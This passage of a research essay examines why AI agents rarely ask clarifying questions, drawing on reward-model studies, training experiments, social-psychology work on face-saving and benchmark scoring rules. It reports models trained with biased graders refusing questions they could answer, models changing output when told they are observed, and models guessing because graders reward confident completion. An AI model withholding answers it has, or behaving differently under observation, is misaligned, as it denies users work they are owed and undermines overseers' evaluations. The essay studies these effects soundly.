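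13.77 ÷ (13.77 + 18.35) = 43%

of cases, where no effect would give 50%. This is some way from the near-certain loss that a question suffers under a binary grader.

A language model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, so the count can't show how people judge questions. It is also unclear what lowered the ratings, because the search picked up any question at all, including rhetorical ones, offers of further help and quiz questions that the user had asked for. Weaker models might also write more stray questions, in which case the low ratings would reflect poor responses that happened to contain them. A useful count would include only questions that sought information missing from the user's request.

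A mild skew can still matter, because reward models sometimes exaggerate what is in their data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with five features, such as jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the training dataset, when only one of two responses had jargon, human raters picked it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on that dataset disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed in jargon. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The skew against questions, which had a 43% preference rate, might grow in the same way, but the study did not test questions.

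The closest evidence on uncertainty comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who examined five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others plain. A sensible reward model would rank the answers in this order:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

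All five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which reverses the last step. Hedging the correct answer also made the models 22.6% less accurate, on average, at picking it over a wrong one. The researchers removed the component of the models' internal activations that distinguished hedged from plain answers, and the penalty for hedging shrank. The wording itself therefore caused at least part of the penalty.

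A hedged answer still contains an answer, unlike a clarifying question, so a reward model that scores hedging low might score a question even lower. But the test questions were complete problems in mathematics and general knowledge, and a reward model could have learned to score a question highly when a request is incomplete. The results support the broad idea that reward models give higher scores to confident completion, but the size of any penalty on questions remains unknown.

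Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models give lower scores to long-winded correct answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected for raters' preference for long answers. This weakens one reason to expect training to penalize questions, which is that they are short. However, the concise answers in that test averaged about 170 words, so a ten-word question is much shorter than the responses it covered.

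Researchers could run a simple, direct test with two versions of the school request, one that defines "overcrowded" and one that doesn't. For each version, a reward model would score a finished ranking and the question "What counts as overcrowded?" It should score the ranking higher when the term is defined and the question higher when it isn't. None of these reward-model studies made that comparison. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* uses an off-the-shelf reward model to score clarifying questions, but only to rank them against one another. The grader that Reflection AI built for Beam penalizes some questions by design, so it isn't evidence of a preference learned unintentionally from ratings.

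### Rewards for correct answers

The evidence that rewards change behaviour is much stronger for outcome rewards, although most of it is about models declining to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They invited the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

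The researchers tested the models on unanswerable questions, including math problems with a necessary condition deleted, both before and after training. All four models said "I don't know" less often after training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, though its score on ordinary school-level ones fell from 90% to 85%. This is close to an ideal test of the causal claim, because the two runs shared a model, a training method and 90% of the problems. However, the smallest model declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems after the same training.

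The change also carried over to factual questions, where this model's rate of declining rose from 9% to 99%. But every question in the factual test was unanswerable, and the only answerable questions tested were in mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well.

Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, shows that a few grading errors can teach a model to refuse most questions of one type. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned either to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain, and a grading model decided which answers to reward. One grader wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that grader refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals.

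Yue then changed only those twelve verdicts by hand in another grader, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The model could still name the capitals, and with "I don't know" blocked, it answered 94% of the questions correctly. Training with this grader had made it withhold answers it could give, much as the incentive view supposes that training with graders makes models withhold questions. Here the model became too cautious, but the result shows that a few biased verdicts can change whether a model answers questions it never saw in training.

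Rewards can also be designed to make models more cautious about incomplete tasks. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training models on a mixture of roughly 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable problems. The reward favored accuracy, including correct abstentions, and discouraged models from continuing to reason after they had identified what was missing, and the models abstained more. Whether reinforcement learning makes models more or less cautious therefore depends on what is rewarded.

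All of these studies measured "I don't know" or similar responses. The same pressure should apply to questions when nobody can reply. But training can only reduce a behaviour that a model already shows. If a model asks only one question in a thousand attempts to begin with, a bad reward has few questions to remove, so something else must explain why the model rarely asks.

### Which stage of training does the harm

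*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant to asking questions because it counts asking for clarification as a form of abstention. In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state her weight. A model passes by pointing out that the weight is missing, asking for it or declining to give a dose.

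They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Over the full course of training, the model got better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question, but not on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog. Abstention on these fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any ratings or outcome rewards, and fell further in the final stage, which trained on outcome rewards. The drop in the final stage fits the incentive view, but much of the decline came earlier, when the model was only imitating examples.

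The paper's best-known result is that reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without reasoning training. The two reasoning models in that comparison, s1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, learned mainly by imitating worked examples rather than from the outcome rewards that people often associate with reasoning. The difference is therefore better evidence about the effect of imitating those examples than about the effect of rewards.

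### Training with someone to ask

Outcome rewards seem to work differently when someone can answer the agent's questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a codebase that a vague problem report concerned. The agent could use a tool to question a simulated user. One version of the training rewarded only the final result.

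That version's score for finding the right code rose from 39 to 57 out of 100, while its interaction score barely changed, from 44 to 42. An agent fails on interaction if it asks anything the user can't easily answer or silently returns a wrong solution to a vague request, so the score doesn't measure how many questions it asks. Since silent errors should become rarer as results improve, the flat score may mean that poor questions became more common. Sun and colleagues do report that agents trained without a reward for good questions ask users many low-quality ones. This over-asking is what the incentive view predicts when questions aren't penalized, and it counts against any general claim that outcome rewards stop agents from asking questions.

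Even a small penalty for asking questions can make models ask too few again, depending on the training method. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out what a speaker is referring to, and unnecessary questions reduce its reward. The table shows how often three versions of the model stopped after exactly the right number of questions.

| Training method | Two questions needed | Three questions needed |
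|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with ArCHer | 65% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning with BACE | 85% | 83% |

The version trained with ArCHer usually failed by giving its answer one question too early. BACE, a different reinforcement learning method, did about as well as supervised training on the shorter cases and better on the longer ones, so answering early can't be blamed on reinforcement learning in general. ArCHer may have struggled because a reward at the end of a conversation gives only a weak signal about whether the third question was worth asking.

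### Causes other than ratings and rewards

Models may learn to answer rather than ask from the web text they are first trained on. Shaikh and colleagues point out that models already lean towards following instructions before anyone trains them to, perhaps because the web contains so many how-to articles. The Llama figures from the earlier experiment count against this as a full explanation. Before any further training, Llama 7B wrote clarifications in 3.01% of its messages, almost exactly the human rate. However, it was continuing conversations in which a human supporter had already asked questions, and it might have asked far fewer if given only a request.

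The example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning are a more likely cause. In UltraChat, the set used to fine-tune Mistral, the assistant asks a question in only 11.83% of the samples. During this stage, Llama's rate of clarifications fell from 3.01% to 2.24%, and Tülu abstained less often on incomplete questions. Mistral showed no trend, but the first of its ten evenly spaced versions probably came a tenth of the way through, too late to catch an early fall.

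Changing the training examples changes how often a model asks. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, trained two copies of one base model on about 10,800 mathematics problems. Roughly half the problems were incomplete, and the example response to each of those was a question. The copy trained on only the final responses asked a question on 78% of new problems that lacked a premise. The copy trained on the reasoning as well asked on 57%. Qwen's own reasoning model, which has the same base, asked on 52%. All three models had explicit permission to ask, and the researchers trained their two without ratings or rewards.

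But the copy that asked most also solved the fewest of the complete problems, 73% compared with 81% for the copy trained on reasoning. For code, *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports a similar benefit from examples. The fine-tuned model's questions were good 52% of the time, compared with 23% for DeepSeek Chat.

A shortage of such examples may not be why other models seldom ask, even if adding them makes a model ask more. Still, if a few thousand examples can make a model ask, a developer whose examples nearly always show an immediate answer should expect few questions, even if the rewards used afterwards are perfectly fair. This explanation is consistent with the claim that training makes models ask less, since supervised fine-tuning is a form of training. But it implies a different remedy, because changing scores and ratings would not change the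 examples.

System prompts can also outweigh the effect of training. When Shaikh and colleagues added a short paragraph telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, its follow-up rate in the support conversations rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. Clarifications rose only from 0% to about 1%, and they matched the supporters' timing no better than chance. A difference between two products could therefore come more from their hidden system prompts than from their training.

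In some agent software, an agent can ask a question only by stopping work. That would explain why agents in those products don't ask, and a developer could fix it without retraining the model. But it doesn't explain the tests in which agents had a tool for asking and neglected it. And in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents without training in interaction gained little from being able to ask.

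### The strongest and weakest links

The best-supported step in the argument is that a grader's verdicts affect a model's willingness to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song altered a tenth of the training problems and Yue altered twelve verdicts, and in both cases the models' behaviour changed a great deal. These experiments concern models saying "I don't know". The comparable evidence for asking questions is the moderate drop in follow-up questions after preference training.

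The first step in the argument, that raters and reward models mark down useful clarifying questions, has the weakest support. The evidence is mainly the UltraFeedback count, in which a model did the rating and any question mark could count as a question. Su and Cardie also blame rewards, but they tested finished models and didn't train any. There is even less evidence for leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the ratings or the versions from before preference training. A developer could privately gather much of the missing evidence by giving versions saved before and after each training stage the same incomplete tasks, with a user who replies, and counting the useful questions each version asks.

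## How far the comparison with social embarrassment holds

A newcomer who is afraid of looking foolish can guess what "overcrowded" means instead of asking, and hand in the same wrong ranking as an agent whose training gave no credit for questions. But if the causes differ, a remedy for one may do little for the other. Reassurance from the manager might be enough to get the newcomer to ask, but it wouldn't undo the agent's training.

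### What people risk by asking

Sociologists call what the newcomer stands to lose "face". Goffman (1955), in *On Face-Work*, defines it as the positive social value that people claim by how they present themselves in an encounter. A newcomer who presents as a competent analyst has made such a claim, and asking a basic question can undercut it. Losing face is also awkward for the others present, according to *E. Goffman, Interaction Ritual (1967)*, the University of Edinburgh's summary of the book that reprints the essay.

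In *Feedback as an individual resource*, Ashford and Cummings (1983) applied a similar idea to offices. They argued that employees who ask for feedback reveal that they need it, which others may take for weakness, and so expected employees to ask less when others can see them. In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) tested this with 67 students, who played a manager answering ten office memos and could request feedback on each response after choosing it.

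Some students worked in a private cubicle. Others had two observers sitting nearby and a large screen that showed their work, including their requests for feedback but not the feedback. The researchers told half of the observed students that the observers were judging what kind of person they were, and told the other half that the observers were not. They also told some students how often earlier participants had asked for feedback. The table shows the average number of requests out of ten.

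| What students heard about earlier participants | Alone | Observers not judging | Observers judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rarely asked | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| They usually asked | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| All students | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Students asked for feedback about 40% less often when observers were judging them than when they were alone. They were also more nervous about asking, though no more anxious about the task in general. Once the analysis controlled for these feelings, the audience had no significant effect of its own, which suggests that it worked mainly through nervousness. Each group had only seven or eight students. The feedback also came too late for students to change their responses, so it was less useful than the answer to a clarifying question. They might have tolerated more nervousness if they had had more to gain from asking.

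Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2018), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, separate two reasons for such reluctance. One is signalling: if able people need help less often, asking for it is evidence of low ability. Suppose half of new analysts are able, and able analysts need help with 20% of tasks while the others need it with 60%. If everyone who needs help asks for it, a manager who hears a question should lower their estimate of the chance that the asker is able from 50% to 25%. The other reason is shame, which can hold people back even when the person they would ask already knows how able they are.

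In one experiment, low-ability participants became 55% less likely to seek information when the need for it was linked to cognitive ability. Signalling had a stronger effect than shame overall, though shame was especially pronounced between people who were socially close.

By this logic, a good clarifying question should be among the least embarrassing to ask. If nobody could know what the official means by "overcrowded", able and less able analysts would need to ask equally often, and asking would reveal nothing about their ability. But newcomers can't be sure that nobody knows, because the definition might have been in a handbook that everyone received on the first day.

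A field experiment in India suggests that this worry affects behaviour. In *When Less is More*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues studied ways of spreading information after the government withdrew the largest banknotes in 2016. When they informed everyone, publicly announcing that they had done so worsened all three outcomes they measured. They propose that people need help to use such information but fear that asking will make them look unable or unwilling to understand what they have been told. Su and Cardie found a similar pattern in language models, which asked less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The models had no reputation to protect, so the similarity may be only in behaviour.

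People also avoid asking questions for reasons other than embarrassment. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models, reports that people seldom asked when wording was ambiguous. In most cases, the speaker seemed to have left the wording loose deliberately to save effort. When people did ask, they typically acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. A newcomer who guesses without asking may therefore just be working efficiently, and defenders of the user-burden view say the same about agents.

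### An audience and a scoring rule

Goffman located face in the encounter rather than in anyone's mind, which makes his idea easier to apply to a chatbot. A chatbot presents itself as a competent assistant, and people judge it by how well it keeps that up. Training on preference ratings uses those judgements to shape its behaviour. A rater who prefers a tidy ranking to a question may be reacting to the question much as the newcomer fears the manager will. The comparison is weaker for outcome rewards, because a program that checks whether a list of schools is correct forms no impression of the agent. A question earns no reward simply because it isn't a list of schools.

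The two penalties also vary differently from question to question. Under a single-turn binary grader, an agent that asks a question gives up whatever chance it had of guessing right, so the penalty is smallest when the agent has the least idea what the user meant. The same question may embarrass the newcomer most, if every competent colleague would know the answer.

If agents closely followed the grader's scoring incentives, they would ask most readily when a guess was almost certain to fail. Yet on HiL-Bench, where nearly every guess fails, two of the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested asked far fewer questions than there were gaps to fill. Those models may have failed to notice the gaps, or training may have left them with a general habit of not asking. In neither case would they be weighing how each question would affect their score.

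Timing is a clearer difference. The students in the memo experiment anticipated the observers' judgement as they decided whether to ask. An agent's training is over before the official writes the request, and no grader is present when the agent decides. Sending the observers away would therefore change the students' behaviour at once, whereas removing the grader would change the agent's only after more training. People have trained habits too, though, and someone whose teachers sighed at every question may stay quiet in front of a patient manager.

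In both cases, the penalty for asking may be out of proportion to how much the people being asked mind. In a second study, Ashford and Northcraft had 312 college staff with supervisory duties read about a fictional colleague who requested either feedback on a presentation or a copy of an article. When the story described him as a superior performer, asking for feedback raised the average rating of his potential from 3.80 to 4.18. When it described him as average, the rating barely changed, from 2.96 to 2.93. Strong performers who keep quiet to protect their reputations may be giving up a chance to improve them, although real colleagues might be less generous.

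Something similar may be true of chatbots. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people were more satisfied with an assistant that first asked them two questions, while the ratings in UltraFeedback slightly favored responses without a question. The parallel is loose, because a language model produced the UltraFeedback ratings and the tasks were different.

### Who pays for a wrong guess

The comparison holds best for who bears the consequences and when. Both a person and an AI agent face an immediate penalty for asking, while the harm from a wrong guess comes later and falls mostly on other people.

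The rule for asking can show how this leads to silence. Let h be the share of the benefit of a right result that reaches the newcomer, and let s be the social cost of the question. A newcomer who considers only their own interests will ask when

h × (q − p) > s,

while the department would want the question whenever q − p > c. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.9, a newcomer who receives a tenth of the benefit gains 0.05 by asking. If the social cost is 0.1, they will stay quiet, even though the question would have been worth 0.45 to the department after subtracting the official's burden of 0.05.

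Newcomers usually face consequences for a bad guess, because a colleague may trace the mistake and remember it. An agent faces them only in training, where a low score makes similar responses less likely. Under a binary grader, a wrong guess scores 0, the same as a question. After release, a mistake changes the model only if the developer finds out about it and trains on it.

In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) show how late the harm can come. They tested eight leading agents as personal assistants, each serving the same simulated user over many sessions. The users had lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, that they never volunteered. In the early sessions, the user was online and would have answered a question about these preferences. In the later sessions, the user was offline and the agent had to act alone, for example by accepting or declining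 an invitation.

The agents acted as the user would have wanted in only 15% to 24% of the later tasks. When the researchers gave them the relevant preference, this rose to between 83% and 97%, so the agents could do most of the tasks once they had the information. Failing to ask would cause trouble less often in practice than the low scores suggest, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent unaware of the preference would usually get wrong. But the early tasks didn't need the missing information, so an evaluation of those sessions alone would miss the problem, and the user would discover it only later, for example on arriving at a loud party.

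### Whom to ask, and how long one has been there

People choose carefully whom to ask. The new accountants Morrison surveyed took technical questions mostly to supervisors, but went to their peers to learn about the firm's norms and social life. They could also avoid asking. Miller and Jablin call information seeking critical for newcomers, and *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* distinguishes five tactics: asking openly, asking indirectly, going to a third party, observing and testing. Newcomers' choice of tactic depended partly on the source of the information and the social drawbacks of seeking it.

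People can feel almost no embarrassment when they ask a machine a question. Heavy users of language models interviewed for *Beyond Tools* (2025) preferred the models to human advisers on personal matters because they felt no social pressure or judgement. One also liked it when ChatGPT asked questions, such as whether the recipient of a gift usually wore gold or silver. Heavy users are a favourable sample, but their comments suggest that neither asking a chatbot questions nor answering its questions need be embarrassing.

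Models seem to be influenced much less than a newcomer would be by how often the colleague they ask is right. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, which they could either answer or pass to an expert. The prompt stated how often the expert was right and how many points the model would lose by consulting it. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the share of questions passed to the expert by 42 to 72 percentage points, based on the models' confidence in their own answers. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

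Earlier studies that Ashford and Northcraft cite found that new employees sought more information and feedback than longer-serving ones, perhaps because everyone expects a new person to be unsure. Asking may therefore be more acceptable for newcomers than it is later. Yet the staff who read about Bob judged his request for feedback no differently when the story described him as new. The pattern of what Morrison's accountants asked about and whom they asked was stable over the first six months.

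An agent that starts each task without memory of the last is like an employee who is always in their first week. It has no reputation to lose from one day to the next, but it also doesn't keep the answers. The official may have to define "overcrowded" every Monday, so each answer is less useful than it would be to an employee who remembers it.

If the agent does keep the answer and can use it in n similar tasks, the question is worth asking when

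n × (q − p) > c.

If a question raises the chance of success by 0.02 per task and imposes a burden of 0.05, it is worth asking when the answer helps with three tasks, but not when it helps with only one. This makes the results of *Ask Now, Use Later* more surprising, because its agents had a record of their earlier sessions with the user, 28 on average. When the researchers told them that they could ask about lasting preferences and should weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, six of the eight still asked at most one such question in every seven sessions. A human assistant would probably have missed some of these preferences too, since nothing in the early tasks pointed to them, but most would have asked something after a month with the same employer.

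### Whether it matters who is watching

If agents' silence resembles face-saving, they should ask fewer questions when someone is judging them than when nobody is. If it is a trained habit, being judged should make little difference.

None of the available experiments tests this cleanly. Pu and colleagues came closest by giving the agent notes about waiting and busy users, but the notes also told it when to ask.

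Other aspects of models' output do vary with the audience. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 and told the copies different things about who was observing. Their vocabulary became 24% to 25% more varied over a debate when the prompt described the kind of monitoring human evaluators do, 22% with an automated auditor, and 18% with a human audience that was not evaluating them. With only 20 debates in each condition, the small gap between human and automated observers is weak evidence that models treat them differently. The study also measured style, and we can't infer from a wider vocabulary whether an agent would ask what "overcrowded" means.

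In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), six models gave advice on quitting smoking to users with different backgrounds. Users who described themselves as experts received fewer key facts than novices. The paper suggests that the models may treat a claim of expertise as a sign that the basics would seem condescending. That would resemble human tact, but the experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so their claimed expertise may not explain the gap.

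These results make it plausible that an audience could affect how often agents ask questions. But if a model asked less when observed, that would not show it was protecting its reputation. Models learn from text written by people, who behave differently in front of a judge, so a model could reproduce this pattern without having anything at stake. Testing whether models ask less when observed is therefore more useful for ruling out face-saving than for confirming it.

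A fair test could copy the memo experiment. Researchers would give an agent the same incomplete tasks with notes that differed only in who would see its questions and whether that person was assessing its competence. The notes would contain no guidance on when to ask. The researchers would also need to include complete tasks, to see whether the agent was asking about real gaps or just asking more questions.

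The expert experiment by You and colleagues shows that a habit can also produce too many requests for help. At the largest deduction, consulting the expert left a model with −0.5 points even if the expert was right, whereas answering alone earned 0 or 1. All seven models still consulted the expert, in 21% to 94% of cases. In four of them, introducing a small deduction increased consultations by 12 to 14 percentage points. Telling the models that the expert would reply after zero seconds, with no points at stake, increased consultations in five of the seven, by up to 23 percentage points.

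A nervous employee would be unlikely to ask more often because asking had started to cost something. Arithmetic was part of the problem. When the models received the odds and prices as plain numbers, they picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time, although they could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger. An expert offered as an option in every question is also a stronger invitation to ask than a user who is busy with something else. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that models are generally reluctant to admit they need help.

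### Timid behaviour without a timid mind

Training can make a model behave as if it had low self-esteem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable or worthless. On a questionnaire written by clinicians, the models then chose replies that fitted the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on topics the training had not covered.

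The training also changed the models' behaviour on other tasks. Models trained on the "worthless" reactions stated their own needs less often, like an employee who doesn't want to be a bother. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to say "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly. Embarrassment has the opposite effect on the newcomer, who hides a gap in their knowledge for fear of looking incapable.

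Wu, Li and colleagues explain these changes by what the models learned from a few hundred examples, which doesn't require the models to have feelings. The same is true of an agent that learned not to ask questions because they scored badly, so its reluctance isn't evidence that it felt embarrassed. The reluctance also doesn't show whether such a system could feel anything, since the scores would have the same effect either way.

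### Remedies for people and for models

Managers can reduce embarrassment directly. In the memo experiment, hearing that earlier participants usually asked raised the average number of requests only from 5.8 to 6.5, while hearing that they rarely asked lowered it to 2.7. An unwelcoming culture may therefore reduce questions more than a welcoming one increases them. Privacy raised the number of requests more than hearing that others usually asked. Among students who had heard nothing about earlier participants, those working alone made nearly twice as many requests as those with observers judging them. Setting aside ten minutes a day for private questions might therefore help more than telling the whole team that all questions are welcome.

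Correcting people's beliefs can also help. In an interview published by the Mercatus Center, a researcher describes an intervention for people who were too pessimistic about a social norm, and says it worked mainly by reducing the shame or damage to their reputation that they expected from breaking it. Such reassurance needs to be true. A manager can honestly tell a strong performer that asking will make a good impression, but the staff who read about Bob gave an average performer no credit for asking.

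A reassuring note would affect an agent only as an instruction, because the agent does not expect to lose standing by asking. Instructions sometimes work very well, as they did when Vijayvargiya and colleagues encouraged Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check for missing information, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, allowing agents to ask and requiring them to ask each closed at most about 15% of the gap between agents that had to find out a preference and agents that already knew it.

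Building reassurance into a model's character might even backfire. The models that Wu, Li and colleagues trained on "capable" reactions said "I don't know" less often than the "incapable" models. This helped on questions they could answer. The same confidence might lead to more guessing when a request is missing information, though the study did not test this.

Some remedies for embarrassment in people do have counterparts in training. Asking in private helps a newcomer because nobody judges them for it, and developers can do the same for an agent by scoring only the result that follows the user's reply. A norm of asking corresponds to example conversations in which the assistant asks. But only the developer can make these changes, which can reach every copy of the agent at once. A manager can put a newcomer at ease in one conversation, but an official who would gladly answer an agent's questions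 can't retrain it and has to rely on instructions.

Retraining can change behaviour a great deal, at least in the conditions it covers. You et al. fine-tuned three of their models to make better decisions about consulting the expert. On new questions with similar penalties, the points each model lost by choosing the worse option fell by 59% to 87%. However, the models became less consistent across situations where consulting was equally valuable. When waiting for the expert carried a larger penalty than in training, one of the three did worse than before retraining. An agent trained to ask well in chats with a patient user could similarly misjudge when to interrupt a busy one.

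Paying people to ask questions would probably work less well than rewarding models for it. A bonus for each question would encourage staff to ask for show, and wouldn't make them less nervous about questions that revealed a real weakness. Quotas have a similar flaw. When Wu, Zou and colleagues required agents to ask about a lasting preference in every session, seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions identified a preference the user had. Ashford and Northcraft suggest, but did not test, that strong rewards for good performance might outweigh the fear of asking. Such rewards seem more promising because they would give employees a reason to ask only the questions that improve their work.

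They also suggest that managers offer more feedback without waiting to be asked. The equivalent for an agent is fuller instructions. This helps whether the silence comes from embarrassment, habit or a failure to notice the gap, because nobody has to ask. But the person giving the instructions has to know what they have left out, and an official who had realized that "overcrowded" was unclear would probably have defined it.

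## Benchmarks that give questions a fair price

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping existing benchmarks and changing how they award points. Each question would come with a stated confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the scoring that Mohamadi and colleagues stated in their prompts, with the penalty L set to t/(1 − t). Under that scoring, answering pays only if the chance p of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). Here 1 + L equals 1/(1 − t), so the condition becomes

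p > t.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should say "I don't know". The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

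Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but benchmarks have mostly left them out of the prompt, so a model couldn't know how cautious to be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of stating the penalty in the prompt. They gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and compared each model with a more cautious version, which wrote two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Caution lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models gained too.

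All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, unlike the older models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested on medical questions, but the four still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the extra check scored below 0, so it would have done better by declining every question.

### From "I don't know" to a question

Under this rule a clarifying question scores 0, the same as "I don't know". The rule already removes the incentive to make a bad guess. At a threshold of 0.75, an agent with a 0.4 chance of guessing what the official means by "overcrowded" scores an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points by guessing. But the agent has no reason to ask instead of giving up.

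To reward asking, the benchmark needs someone to reply, and it has to score the result that follows the reply. It also needs a charge, c, for the question. If L is the penalty for a wrong answer and q the chance of success after a reply, asking is worth

q − (1 − q) × L − c.

With q at 0.9, L at 3 and c at 0.05, asking and then answering is worth 0.55 points, compared with 0 for giving up and −1.4 for guessing. As before, the agent should ask rather than guess when (q − p)(1 + L) > c. Asking also has to be worth more than giving up. If a reply would raise the chance of success only to 0.7, asking and then answering is worth −0.25.

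The tasks matter as much as the scoring formula. Some must leave out information the agent needs, and these must include a record of what the user meant so that a grader can tell a correct assumption from a wrong one. Other tasks must be complete. If every task is missing information, an agent can do well by always asking, without checking whether it needs to.

### Regret over a whole conversation

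Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built RegretBench, which has a simulated user and charges for questions. Each request has several possible readings. "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", for example, could refer to any of several forts. The simulated user has one reading in mind, and the model may ask up to five questions before answering. The score for a conversation is

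reward = success − charge for length − penalties.

Success is 1 if the answer fits the user's reading and 0 otherwise. The length penalty is proportional to the amount of text the model writes. Further penalties apply to behaviors such as asking questions that don't help distinguish between the readings, asking questions after the meaning is clear, and failing to settle on an answer.

Some requests are harder than others, so the benchmark compares the model with a planning program on the same request:

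regret = planner's reward − model's reward.

The planner has a large advantage, because it has a list of the possible readings and of the questions that separate them, while the model sees only the conversation. A last step divides regret by the amount that asking could have gained:

normalized regret = regret ÷ (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer).

Suppose the planner earns 0.95, the best immediate answer earns 0.45, and a model earns 0.70. The model's regret is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. The possible gain over answering immediately is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, so its normalized regret is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5, meaning it missed half of that gain. A normalized regret of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 means it does worse than that answer.

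The table gives results for six models on factual questions.

| Model | Success | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

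GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout worked out what the user meant about equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions, and the penalty for each question cancelled almost all the benefit. K2-V2 hardly ever asked, so it scored about the same as it would have by answering immediately. Ta and colleagues also ran a smaller test on product searches, in which three models had normalized regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01, so none of them gained anything worthwhile by asking.

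Ta and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt. A short explanation of when to ask and when to answer raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward from 0.566 to 0.586 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.565 to 0.575. A single example of a good conversation raised both rewards by less than 0.01 and slightly lowered both success rates. They describe such prompts as fundamentally altering a model's policy, but these gains are too small to support that claim.

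### Search agents that keep searching

A wrong assumption can do more damage in a long search, because later steps build on it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 planted ambiguities. One question refers to a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award", but two of the studio's games did. An agent that picks the wrong one still finds a real publisher at the next step, so nothing alerts it to the mistake. If the agent asks, the simulated user says which award the game won.

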